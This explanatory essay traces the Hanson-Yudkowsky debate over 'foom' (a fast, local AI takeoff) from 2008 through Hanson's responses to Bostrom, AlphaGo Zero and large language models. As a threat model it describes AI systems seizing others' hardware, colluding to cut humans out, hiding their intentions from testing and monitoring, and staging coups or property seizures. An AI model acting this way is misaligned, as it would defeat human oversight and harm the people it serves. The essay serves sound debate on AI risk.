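# Robin Hanson's Return to the AI-Foom Debate: "I Still Don't Get Foom" and After

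## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2008?

The AI-foom debate is about whether a single artificial intelligence could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. It began between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2008 they shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where they had a first exchange in June and then argued at length, in posts and comments, from mid-November to mid-December. On 29 June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street, they debated whether the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would soon dominate more of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky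 AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), published by MIRI, collects the posts, a transcript of the Jane Street debate and some later commentary. Hanson wrote another post in 2014, which LessWrong, a forum that grew out of the same circle, lists in its guide to the debate.

On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky defined "foom" as "a fast, local increase in capability". Fast meant weeks or hours, though he added ten days later that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Local meant that one system would end up "way the hell smarter than anything else around", able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. The cause would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites the algorithms it thinks with. Speed, locality and this cause don't have to occur together. An economy full of AIs might grow very fast with no one system far ahead, and a project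 might pull ahead through money or theft without its AI ever changing its own code. Hanson objected to the locality, whereas most critics, Yudkowsky observed, objected to the speed.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. Both wanted somebody to work on making it safe. Hanson even expected the world economy to start doubling every few weeks, but he doubted that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of that below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

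The gap between 1 and 10 percent mattered a great deal. If one AI is going to end up in charge, nearly everything depends on what its makers built it to value. Law, insurance and property rights are much more useful if growth is shared. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, the Singularity Institute stated on its website in 2006 that it was seeking funds to build a self-improving AI. Hanson warned that most people who thought such a project could succeed would see it as an act of war, even if its makers intended the AI to have kind values.

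### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky started from the idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that finds rare good designs in a huge space of possible ones. Natural selection and human thought are both examples. Selection produced brains, and brains produced farming, science and computers, but these products hardly ever changed the process that made them. Cats don't improve natural selection, and a physicist who learns calculus still thinks with the same brain structures as the first farmers. Yudkowsky thought that in the few cases where a product did change the process, as with sex in biology or science in human culture, everything afterwards went faster.

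An AI that could redesign itself would have no such barrier. Suppose its programmers ask it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI itself uses the old one. It can install the new algorithm, think somewhat better as a result, and use its improved mind to work on the next component.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. An owner who spends the interest receives the same sum each year, so the total grows linearly, *y* = *mt*, while reinvesting the interest gives *dy/dt* = *my* and compound growth, *y* = *e*^(*mt*). He then considered computing power, which human engineers with unchanging brains had been raising exponentially, as *y* = *e*^*t*. If the engineers themselves ran on the computers they were improving, the equation would become *dy/dt* = *e*^*y*. Its solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), goes to infinity at the finite time *C*. Yudkowsky did not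 believe in the infinity, and he doubted that any equation of this kind could describe a real AI. He was making only the qualitative point that feeding output back into the optimizer changes the shape of the growth curve as well as its pace.

Such a loop can also fizzle. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed up its own code once, but running it again brings no further gain. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb, improved for a while and then stalled. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile. If each neutron releases on average 0.9994 further neutrons, the reaction dies away, and if it releases 1.0006, the reaction grows until something stops it. He thought an AI would likewise either stall or improve explosively, because steady growth at a pace humans could follow would require returns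 to diminish at exactly the right rate.

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting an AI to get past the threshold came from the evolution of the human brain, which is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and broadly similar in layout, yet vastly more capable. Natural selection had not needed a thousand times the effort to get from one to the other. He concluded that improvements to minds do not run into diminishing returns on the way up to human level, and that since human thinking is full of visible flaws, there is no reason for diminishing returns to begin there. Hanson did not see how the last step followed. He replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. This is a strong objection, because the chimpanzee comparison is evidence about how evolution reached human intelligence, and much weaker evidence about how hard it would be for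 a designer to go further.

Yudkowsky also expected hardware to speed up an AI's takeoff. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran two billion cycles a second, so even a week allowed some 10^15 sequential steps. The brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold, while an AI that rented or seized other people's machines might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

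Finally, Yudkowsky claimed that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, the overall design of a mind, and that architecture depends on deep insights, so a small team could be dangerous. At Jane Street he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for a project that adds a few insights of its own to the published ones and improves its AI until it can continue on its own. The project would then keep its gains to itself, since AIs of different designs would struggle to use one another's improvements and biological brains could not use them at all.

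### Hanson's case

Hanson opened the November exchange with an invented company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve one another, and keep the results secret until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe in it. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had been too weak to count because a better screen did not improve his engineers'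 skill enough to speed up the next round.

Hanson thought of minds in much the same way. He held that a mind's abilities come mostly from its content, meaning the accumulated knowledge, skills and detailed solutions that fill its architecture. Even a baby, which seems to learn from raw experience, inherits a lot about which patterns to look for, and its parents steer its attention and tell it things. In a 2010 post he compared minds to New York, whose land is worth trillions of dollars because of how the people on it are organised. A city works well when many details are right, so nobody expects a genius to discover the theory of cities and build one that suddenly outclasses all the others. Hanson thought an AI could likewise improve mainly by gathering more and better content, much of it from outside.

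Hanson also tried to estimate how much insight a foom would take. Twenty discoveries that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective. He estimated that an AI's total capacity to do things would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude to go from less than one human's to more than the whole world's, and he saw no sign in AI research of insights arriving in such numbers. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that an AI would grow that much in a single week. He imagined some years of human effort to reach the critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude up to the invention of advanced nanotechnology, and further growth after that.

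Hanson was not impressed by feedback loops, because economies are full of them. Cheaper transport widens markets, wider markets support more specialised trades, and some of those trades improve transport. Dozens of such loops run at once, yet together they usually produce steady exponential growth, partly because people make the easy improvements first. Anyone can predict explosive growth by picking two factors that speed each other up and leaving out everything that slows them. He compared such predictions to dot-com business plans with hockey-stick sales curves.

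Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about who would keep the gains. Hanson argued that first movers had gained less with each major transition, as knowledge leaked more easily. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, since no other species could copy what they knew. By his account, roughly half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land and half from locals who copied them and intermarried. Industry gave Britain a large lead, but British firms needed trading partners, and other countries learned their methods. Hanson expected AI developers to share standards, buy from one another and leak knowledge too, so the AI sector as a whole might advance rapidly without any one project getting far ahead.

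Yudkowsky thought this did not remove the worst danger. AIs that kept pace with each other could still leave humans behind, and they might agree to cut the slow, unproductive humans out of the system. Hanson replied that the AIs would need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and would hesitate to wreck those institutions by robbing anybody.

### Growth modes and brain emulations

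Hanson based his own forecast on economic history. He divided that history into growth modes, long eras in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate, with abrupt jumps between them. The table gives rounded doubling times from his June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, "Economics of the Singularity".

| Growth mode | Began | Economy doubles about every |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years |
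| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |
| Next mode (forecast) | probably within a century | week to month |

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next jump in the growth rate will resemble the earlier ones. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he described it as a transition of a few years at most, to worldwide growth two or three orders of magnitude faster than today's. Two past jumps are little evidence for predicting a third, and Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not roughly continue at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky's sharper objection was that the same forecast seemed to apply whether the next great invention was a self-improving AI or a pill that added five points of IQ. Hanson said that his figure was an estimate across all the possible inventions, and he did not claim they would all have the same effect.

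Hanson's own candidate for the next jump was the brain emulation, or em, a particular human brain scanned in fine detail and run as software. An em would think and work much as the original person did, and its owners could copy it or run it faster. Hanson thought ems were somewhat more likely than hand-coded AI to come first. Projecting trends forward, he estimated that ems were two to six decades away, while most of the older AI researchers he listened to thought success in their field was many decades away. Yudkowsky expected hand-coded AI to come first, but the two disagreed only modestly on this point.

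Ems also suited Hanson's picture of shared growth. He could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected investors to fund rival projects heavily once one had succeeded. He did not see how the leader could stay much more than a year ahead. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought a year might be enough, because a government could scan a few loyal experts, make millions of copies with identical aims, and set them to improving their own software at thousands of times human speed. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay loyal, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

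### The dispute over method

By December both men suspected that they disagreed less about AI than about what counts as a good reason to believe something about the future. Because new theories are easy to invent, Hanson wanted to test ideas on familiar matters, where evidence is plentiful, before applying them to distant ones. He trusted the concepts of growth economics because thousands of researchers had spent decades checking them against data, and he saw no comparable record for Yudkowsky's ideas about optimization. When he checked those ideas against history, they fit badly. They seemed to imply that writing and science had caused the great accelerations in growth, yet few early farmers could write, and the writing of those who could did little to improve farming.

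Yudkowsky replied that a trend is only as reliable as its causes. Computing power had grown steadily for decades while engineers worked at human speed. If minds running a million times faster replaced them, he argued, the old curve would no longer be a useful guide. For events with no close precedent he recommended what he called the weak inside view, which meant working through the causes and drawing only loose conclusions where the argument is lopsided. He added that Hanson was breaking his own rule. Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers made their labour ever cheaper but never let them think faster than people, and no economist had tested that assumption on real machine minds. Hanson answered that simple growth models always combine the number, speed and skill of workers into a single quantity, and that specialists were the best judges of when this misleads.

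Hanson asked how Yudkowsky could have much confidence in ideas he could not connect to the historical record. Yudkowsky asked which well-tested ideas would have let an observer foresee the rise of human intelligence before humans existed. Hanson granted that some such observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast.

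## Why did Hanson still reject foom in 2014?

In the summer of 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines might come to outthink humanity and how people could keep control of them. Hanson's main complaint was that Bostrom had written some 300 pages, mostly about control, but had taken for granted foom, the event that made control so urgent. Hanson also read a few dozen reviews of the book and found that hardly any reviewer shared this complaint. He explained his objection again in a blog post, "I Still Don't Get Foom", and asked readers to tell him what he was missing.

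### Bostrom's trajectory

Bostrom described one project whose system passes three marks as it improves. At the human baseline, it matches a typical adult who has the information and technology now available in rich countries. At the crossover, the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than outsiders do. At the civilization baseline, it matches the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. The first project would then probably finish its takeoff before a second project began one, because he expected gaps between projects similar to the years between one country's first atomic bomb and the next country's. The winner could become a "singleton", a single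 power in charge of the world.

In November Hanson added a note to his post, saying that Bostrom had given no argument for expecting foom. That was too harsh, at least about speed. Bostrom reasoned from a simple equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the problem resists that effort. Bostrom expected the effort to rise once a human-level machine attracted investment, and to rise again after the crossover, when the machine's own growing ability would add to it. Recalcitrance might be low, since the machine could run on more hardware or read the whole internet. But Hanson was asking why one project would improve much faster than all the others, and that needn't happen even if AI improves quickly.

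The argument for a fast takeoff also had gaps. Katja Grace, who hosted a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's takeoff chapter that October, used Google to illustrate how far from the crossover a project can be. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working time searching. The improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so the next one arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. A participant also asked why a machine that could learn so much from the internet would not have read most of it before reaching human level.

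### Hanson's argument, step by step

Hanson's reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. Intelligence is an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them.
2. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks needs thousands of good modules. A module is Hanson's word for a component, in a brain or in software, that does one kind of mental work.
3. Most progress in software follows cheaper hardware. Good ideas usually exist early and wait until computers can run them at a reasonable price.
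4. The choice of architecture rarely matters much, compared with getting a great many details right.
5. Feedback gives no project an edge if it helps everybody about equally.
6. So a small project cannot innovate faster than the rest of the world put together, and without doing that it cannot overtake the world.

One objection to the first premise is that some people are cleverer than others at nearly everything, which suggests that there is one underlying quantity for a designer to increase. Hanson answered that the same pattern would appear even if the quality of each module varied independently. Most tasks use many modules, so any two tasks are likely to share some, and a person with good ones will tend to do well at both. He thought human modules differed from those of other primates only just enough to let people pass innovations on to one another, and that this was enough for humans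 to win.

The second premise implies that a project would need much better versions of thousands of modules to innovate much better than everybody else across a wide range of fields. Hanson thought this was far beyond a project of the size that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, published notes of a conversation in which he added that the more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one of them. For instance, if a system's ability were a plain average of 1,000 equally important modules, doubling the quality of one would raise the whole by 0.1 percent. Real modules presumably differ in importance, though, and a project could gain much more by finding and improving the few that limit all the others.

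Hanson had less evidence for the fourth premise. In his years as a researcher, which had ended about two decades earlier, he had never seen one reasonable architecture greatly outperform another. That is one person's experience of a young field, and he later partly conceded the point. The third premise counts against a small project, which can't buy much more hardware than its rivals, but not against a rich one.

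The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. Better software does make it easier to write more software, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom both stressed. But a team that improves a module usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets other people build on the result. Everyone outside the project is therefore part of the feedback loop too, and is already trying as hard as possible to innovate. Hanson could not see what would make the loop so much stronger inside one small project. Some people hoped a project could specialise in the theory of innovation or intelligence itself, but he doubted there was much useful theory to find.

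Hanson finished with an analogy about somebody in the year 1000 who knows that a powerful thing called industry is coming, and that it involves iron and coal, but doesn't understand what it is. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry, carries it into the town square and orders everybody to bow. In fact industry needed thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in different places to run it. The analogy illustrates his view but can't support it, because the dispute is about whether superintelligence resembles industry in this way.

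Hanson made an exception for ems, or brain emulations. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so the first one that fully works could bring a sudden gain. It would also move a great deal of existing intelligence into machines at once, whereas software developers have to create intelligence bit by bit. His argument covered only software, which he thought might take centuries to rival people.

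### What one project would have to do

Some invented numbers, used here purely as an illustration, give an idea of how much foom requires. Suppose a project starts with 1/10,000 as much capability as the rest of the world. It needs about 13.3 doublings to catch up with a world that stands still, because 2^13.3 is roughly 10,000. If the world is growing too, the time to catch up is

*t* = 13.3 ÷ (1/*P* − 1/*W*)

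where *P* is the project's doubling time and *W* is the world's.

| Project doubles every | World doubles every | Project catches up after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 days | 15 years | 4 weeks |
| 7.5 years | 15 years | 200 years |
| half a month | 1 month | 13 months |
| 2.1 days | 2.1 days | never |

To catch up in four weeks, the project must grow about 2,600 times as fast as today's world economy. If AI speeds up everybody equally, as in the last row, the project becomes 10,000 times as capable in four weeks, but its share of the total does not change. The third row supports Hanson less. He expected the economy to double every week to month in its next growth mode, and a project that grew twice as fast as that economy could catch up in about a year. But it would have to keep growing twice as fast through 26 doublings of its own while everyone else tried to copy it.

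A project might also be able to seize power before it matched the whole world, for example by inventing a decisive weapon. But even if it needed only 1 percent of the world's capability, it would still have to double about every four days to reach that level in four weeks.

### The objections, and "Irreducible Detail"

Readers responded to Hanson's invitation in the comments, some of them years later. One suggested that intelligence might have a simple core, such as a universal learning method, and a general trick for applying it to different subjects. Any improvement to the core would then improve all the modules at once, so it would no longer matter that there were thousands of them. The same reader was willing to accept Hanson's view if better learning really did require getting better at hundreds of separate kinds of learning, a question that evidence could settle.

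Bostrom had considered a similar possibility. He wrote that if programmers lacked one key insight for a long time, an AI might leap from below human level to far above it when they found it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this as inconsistent with sixty years of slow but steady progress. But the historical record can't rule it out, because progress could look slow and steady until somebody found the missing insight.

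Hanson's fullest answer is in a follow-up post from 2014, *Irreducible Detail*. He listed five fields in which the best general theories themselves imply that no cheap general theory will ever supply the details:

- **Thermodynamics:** learning the exact state of a physical system has a high minimum cost, set by its entropy.
- **Finance:** predicting the returns of particular assets would be so profitable that few people can often do it.
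- **Cryptography:** a good code looks random, and codebreakers need to know many specific things about specific codes.
- **Innovation:** anybody who could cheaply foresee inventions would profit from them and bring them forward.
- **Ecosystems:** the features of each species fit those of many others, so predicting one detail requires knowing a great many more.

He then proposed intelligence as a sixth. He argued that brains and ordinary software are both smart because they contain many powerful tools that work well in our world without being fully general. If most of the value comes from accumulating these expensive tools, there may be no grand theory that would give its discoverer an overwhelming lead. Hanson called this his main reason for doubting foom.

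A reader of *Irreducible Detail* objected that Hanson's list of five fields mixes systems that have a fixed limit on how well anyone can predict them with systems that adapt to each new theory and become as unpredictable as before. Markets and codes are hard largely because other people work to keep them hard, but nobody is working to make intelligence hard to design. Predicting details from a theory also differs from learning them from examples. The world may well be full of detail that no theory can compress, but one simple learning method might still absorb much of it. Hanson's five fields are good evidence that a mind needs a lot of content, but much weaker evidence that it needs hundreds of ways to acquire it.

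The reader who proposed a simple core also asked how many copies of the mathematician John von Neumann it would take to equal everybody else working on AI, and guessed fewer than ten, possibly one. To test this, the reader imagined von Neumann competing with the other geniuses of the Manhattan Project. It seemed a little implausible that one von Neumann would beat fifty of them, but almost certain that ten would. If a small advantage in thinking produces a large advantage in results, a project can get far ahead of its rivals without being vastly better than them.

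This is a good objection to Hanson's assumption that a project must greatly improve thousands of modules. But the reader gave the lone von Neumann all the money and staff of a Manhattan Project, which a small project would not have. The reader also recognized that Hanson could agree that three von Neumanns would beat the whole industry, but deny that one team could build them while every other team was stuck with slightly lesser geniuses.

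Another commenter argued that big changes often come from asking a better question, without any new tools. The commenter cited Ignaz Semmelweis, who cut hospital deaths by having doctors wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean, who reorganised shipping around a standard metal box. These examples show that one idea can matter enormously, but they are weaker evidence for foom, because other hospitals and shipping lines could copy the ideas, so neither man's lead grew into control of his field.

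A project could try to prevent such copying by keeping its gains secret. Hanson replied that isolation also cuts a project off from the revenue it needs to grow. That depends on who funds it, since the US government funded the Manhattan Project even though it earned no revenue. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argued more broadly that foom would need three rare things at once: very lumpy advances (progress that comes in a few large jumps), technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A commenter replied that the first two might well come together, since an AI able to improve itself would probably advance quickly and broadly. If so, the combination is less improbable than it looks, though the project would still have to keep its gains secret.

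### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from human games and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network with no handcrafted features, and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It passed the best human players after three days and became the strongest version yet.

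Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, called AlphaGo Zero "an element of evidence" for his side. He did not claim that it refuted Hanson, though in the LessWrong copy he wrote more bluntly that the situation looked nothing like Hanson's hypothesis. The program discarded the openings and tactics that Go players had built up over centuries, and it played better. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge of this kind to slow AI down. He had also expected AI companies to depend on components from many suppliers, but one laboratory built AlphaGo Zero with a fairly simple design. Yudkowsky thought that if others could not quickly copy it, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's "silo of expertise" in making known ideas work.

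The speed impressed Yudkowsky most. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI rewriting its own code. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast. He granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate its own experience, but pointed out that people still needed centuries to learn to play it well.

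Hanson replied that he had never denied that AI could make fast progress on a narrow task. He doubted that one system would outgrow the whole world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero an excellent addition to them, but argued that people solve most problems by combining such tools in complicated ways, where the details matter more than the architecture. He had drawn the same distinction in an earlier post, *How Different AGI Software*, which compared the scope of a human-level AI to that of a nation, and that of a Go program to that of an ordinary software product.

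One critic felt Hanson was treating the result as no evidence at all. Earlier game programs had relied on complicated combinations of parts, and a simpler design had now replaced them and done better. Hanson answered by comparing the result to a terrorist attack. A large attack is some evidence that attacks are getting worse, but each quiet day is slight evidence that they are not, so one attack after a long quiet spell may leave the estimate unchanged. This reasoning is sound if somebody has estimated in advance how often large attacks should occur. Hanson had not said how many powerful general tools his view allowed, or how soon, so it was hard to tell when there had been too many.

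The comments on Yudkowsky's LessWrong copy contain evidence for both sides. By December 2017 DeepMind had trained a version of AlphaGo Zero on chess for a day, and it had beaten Stockfish, a leading chess engine, so the method was evidently not specific to Go. But one commenter estimated very roughly that the new program had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, and that Stockfish might have played as well with the same hardware. That fits Hanson's claim that hardware drives most progress. Another commenter calculated that a person who plays two games of Go a day for sixty years plays about 44,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero had played some five million against itself. Needing so much practice is not a problem in a game that a computer can play quickly and safely, but it would be a serious handicap in running a factory or treating patients, where each trial takes time and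 can do damage.

AlphaGo Zero therefore weakened Hanson's position on architecture more than his position on foom. It showed that a simple design could do without a large body of human knowledge, at least where a program could practise without limit. But DeepMind's lead in Go gave it no comparable lead in anything else, and DeepMind, as part of Google, was hardly a small project. Hanson accepted that nobody could easily prove either view wrong, and thought the best evidence would come from measuring the complexity of the most capable and broadest systems.

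In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, published by the AI research group AI Impacts, Hanson said he could change his mind if he saw big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and especially if human brains had important architectural differences from those of other primates. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, thought the evidence on primates had shifted towards Hanson's view. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most tests of mental ability and clearly better only at learning from others. McCluskey asked why, if humans had a much better general design, it would be so hard to see at that age. One possible answer is that a better way of learning shows its value only after years of use. Learning from others may also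 depend on an architectural change, and a machine with the same ability could read what people have written far faster than any child.

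## What did Hanson keep and revise after large language models arrived?

The next wave of AI after AlphaGo Zero was large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of human writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). By 2022 these models could answer questions, translate and write computer code. One fairly simple design now handled many kinds of task, so Hanson could no longer dismiss the progress as narrow. Some people urged him to change his mind, and in May 2022 he responded with a blog post, *Foom Update*.

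### The 2022 update

Hanson agreed that the new systems performed impressively on a wide range of tasks, though he thought they were still far from displacing people in any large share of their work. In his view, their relevance to foom depended on how they had become so capable. In the foom scenario, a system rewrites itself, and its values shift unpredictably as it does. The real systems did almost no self-improvement, and he thought their values were simple and quite separate from the rest of the system. The best of them were also not much better than the second and third best. He considered this only weak evidence against foom, because he thought AI broader and more capable than a human mind was still a long way off.

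Hanson was right that the systems of 2022 did not redesign themselves. But one reader of *Foom Update* described a feedback loop involving human researchers, which the reader called "human-assisted foom". Ready-made software kits and faster tests made it easier for researchers to try new AI designs, which led to better AI and better kits. This differs considerably from foom as Yudkowsky defined it, since rival researchers can use the same kits, but it means that AI can speed up its own development without any system rewriting itself.

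Hanson's claim about values is weaker. A developer can state the training goal of a language model in one line, but the model's actual tendencies come from the same billions of numbers that hold everything else it has learned. In 2023 a reader asked him about mesa-optimizers, trained systems that pursue a goal other than the one their developers trained them on. Hanson replied that he thought he understood such ideas but did not think they were directly relevant to his argument.

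Hanson partly revised his view of architecture. In 2014 he had written that he had never seen one reasonable architecture greatly outperform another. He now accepted that the new systems suggested "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though not obviously a larger influence than in most earlier AI systems. But if architecture had mattered this much all along, he was wrong in 2014, and if it had not, its influence had grown. The concession barely weakened his case against foom, because a better design gives one project a lasting lead only if other projects can't copy it, and the small gaps between the leading systems suggested that they could.

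### "AI Risk, Again"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many people who tried it were alarmed. Hanson restated his whole position in a March 2023 post, "AI Risk, Again". He started from his theory of growth modes. If past trends continue, he wrote, the world economy will go through a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, and will then double every few months or faster. He thought AI was the most likely cause, whether as ems (emulations of human brains) or in some more alien form. By his figures, a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months, and a further jump in growth might follow within a year or two.

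Hanson did not expect a quiet future, so he had to explain how ordinary humans would keep control of organisations run by AIs. His answer drew on the idea of control rents, the gains that leaders take for themselves at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Leaders take more at non-profits and publicly traded companies than at privately held ones, and more from people who are culturally distant from them, such as the poor. Generals sometimes take over a whole country. But competition usually keeps the losses tolerable, even though a large organisation is already a kind of superintelligence compared with any one person. Hanson expected AIs to be harder to control than human managers because they would be faster, more competent and stranger, but he thought people could live with rents two or four times as high as today's.

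An invented example shows why he was so relaxed about this. Suppose leaders now take 5 percent of an organisation's output. If their share quadruples to 20 percent, the owners keep 80 percent. If output also doubles every three months, it grows sixteenfold in a year, and the owners end up more than thirteen times as rich as when they started.

But rents stay at 20 percent only while somebody can enforce the owners' claims. A dishonest manager takes a limited share because courts and shareholders are stronger than the manager. Hanson answered that each AI venture would be a small part of the world, so an occasional coup inside one would do little harm to everyone else. That answer does not cover many AIs acting together. He also noted that economists who study agents had not found that cleverer agents extract more rent. Their research compares people with other people, so it is weak evidence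 about a much wider gap in intelligence.

A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* made the related complaint that Hanson treated AI coups as a special worry only for people who expect lumpy progress. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano does not expect lumpy progress but worries about AI coups anyway, and the commenter wanted Hanson to say which of Christiano's premises he rejected.

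Hanson then listed what the foom scenario requires all at once:

- One small venture finds an extremely powerful innovation and keeps everybody else from using it.
- The resulting system becomes far smarter in nearly every important field.
- It also solves the huge problem of coordinating its own parts.
- It acts as an agent with its own plans, where most software is a tool.
- Its behaviour, which had matched its owners' goals in earlier tests, ends up almost completely unrelated to them.
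- Testing and monitoring fail, because the change is too fast or because the system hid its intentions.

Hanson accepted that nothing known rules this out, but he was disappointed that so many people thought it likely. Humanity, farming and industry may each have begun with a single innovation, but those were the three biggest innovations in human history, and even then large parts of the world grew together.

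The list combines what would make one system overwhelmingly powerful with what would make it deadly. A system could foom and remain loyal to its owners, who would still end up in charge of everybody else. A system could also be deadly without its goals changing as it grew more powerful, since, as one reader pointed out, they might have been wrong from the start.

Hanson wanted to wait before working on control of future AI. He thought people in 2023 knew about as little about it as someone in 1500 knew about the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century, and so could do little to work out how to control it. He thought they should save their resources for later, or improve control of existing organisations, for instance with decision markets, in which people bet on the consequences of a choice before it is made. He had already told AI Impacts in September 2019 that people would understand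 the problem better later, and that effort now could go to other things. He expected a ten-year transition to leave plenty of time for ordinary software testing to catch problems. Waiting is reasonable if his growth forecast is right. But if foom is possible, the system people would learn the most from might also be the one that nobody can stop, so the case for waiting can't also be an argument against foom.

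Hanson also thought acting early could do lasting damage. He said bursts of alarm about automation had come about every three decades since the 1930s, and that each had been mistaken. He blamed regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios for keeping nuclear power from reaching most of its potential for seventy years. Some people argued that even a tiny risk of extinction justified slowing AI down. Hanson replied that they were assuming progress would only be delayed, when it might never come.

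On 7 March Hanson added a note about next-token predictors. Some people had argued that with enough data and hardware these models would match or exceed human performance, and that developers could train them to predict actions as well as words. Hanson answered that foom would also require a system to be very good at designing and testing new AI architectures, and that even then success was not guaranteed. This is among the easiest of his conditions to check, and AI systems have since taken over a growing share of AI research.

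### Are people treating AIs as an alien "other"?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a petition for a six-month pause in AI research. In April, Hanson argued against a pause in *What are reasonable AI fears*. He wrote that frightened people often band together by marking some group as dangerously different, and that they were now "othering" AIs in this way. He attributed this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, which grew because nobody knew what future AIs would be like.

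Hanson thought the most likely future looked like "lawful capitalism". Many organisations would supply competing AIs, and would test them carefully because they would suffer most of the harm from any failure. Where a failure could hurt outsiders more, he was willing to extend liability law and perhaps require companies to carry insurance. He also proposed insurance for workers that would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs, funded by a worldwide portfolio of the things AIs need, such as hardware, energy and land. He preferred this to a basic income paid from local taxes, because the new wealth might be concentrated in a few countries.

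Hanson also considered a violent revolution. He advised against enslaving AIs that might resent it, and thought that freeing them would cost little, since AIs are easy to copy and competition would keep their wages near subsistence. A coalition of AIs might still try to seize human property, but he observed that working adults could already band together to rob the retired and don't. He credited this mostly to law, social disapproval and the robbers' fear of becoming the next victims, and rather little to kindness. That fear restrains a group only while others could plausibly turn on it, so this argument also depends on no AI, or alliance of AIs, getting far ahead.

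In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, another post from April 2023, Hanson argued that humanity's descendants would be "unaligned" even without AI. Human culture is very flexible and has changed about as fast as technology, and he expected technological change to speed up more than fiftyfold within a century or so. People alive today might therefore come into conflict with more powerful descendants with different values. He hoped the older minds could retire and live off their investments, but admitted that this was "far from assured" if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years does now. He was much less confident here than in March, when he predicted that humans as a whole would do fine.

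The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the charge of othering in an essay of January 2024, reconstructing it as an argument in three steps. First, people who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people or seize their property, and to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. Second, neither expectation is true. Third, the extra fear is therefore just partiality towards one's own group. Carlsmith pointed out that the argument depends on the second step. Drawing a line is not in itself a prejudice, since any ethics involves drawing lines somewhere, and people already exclude apples, laptops and Furby toys from moral concern.

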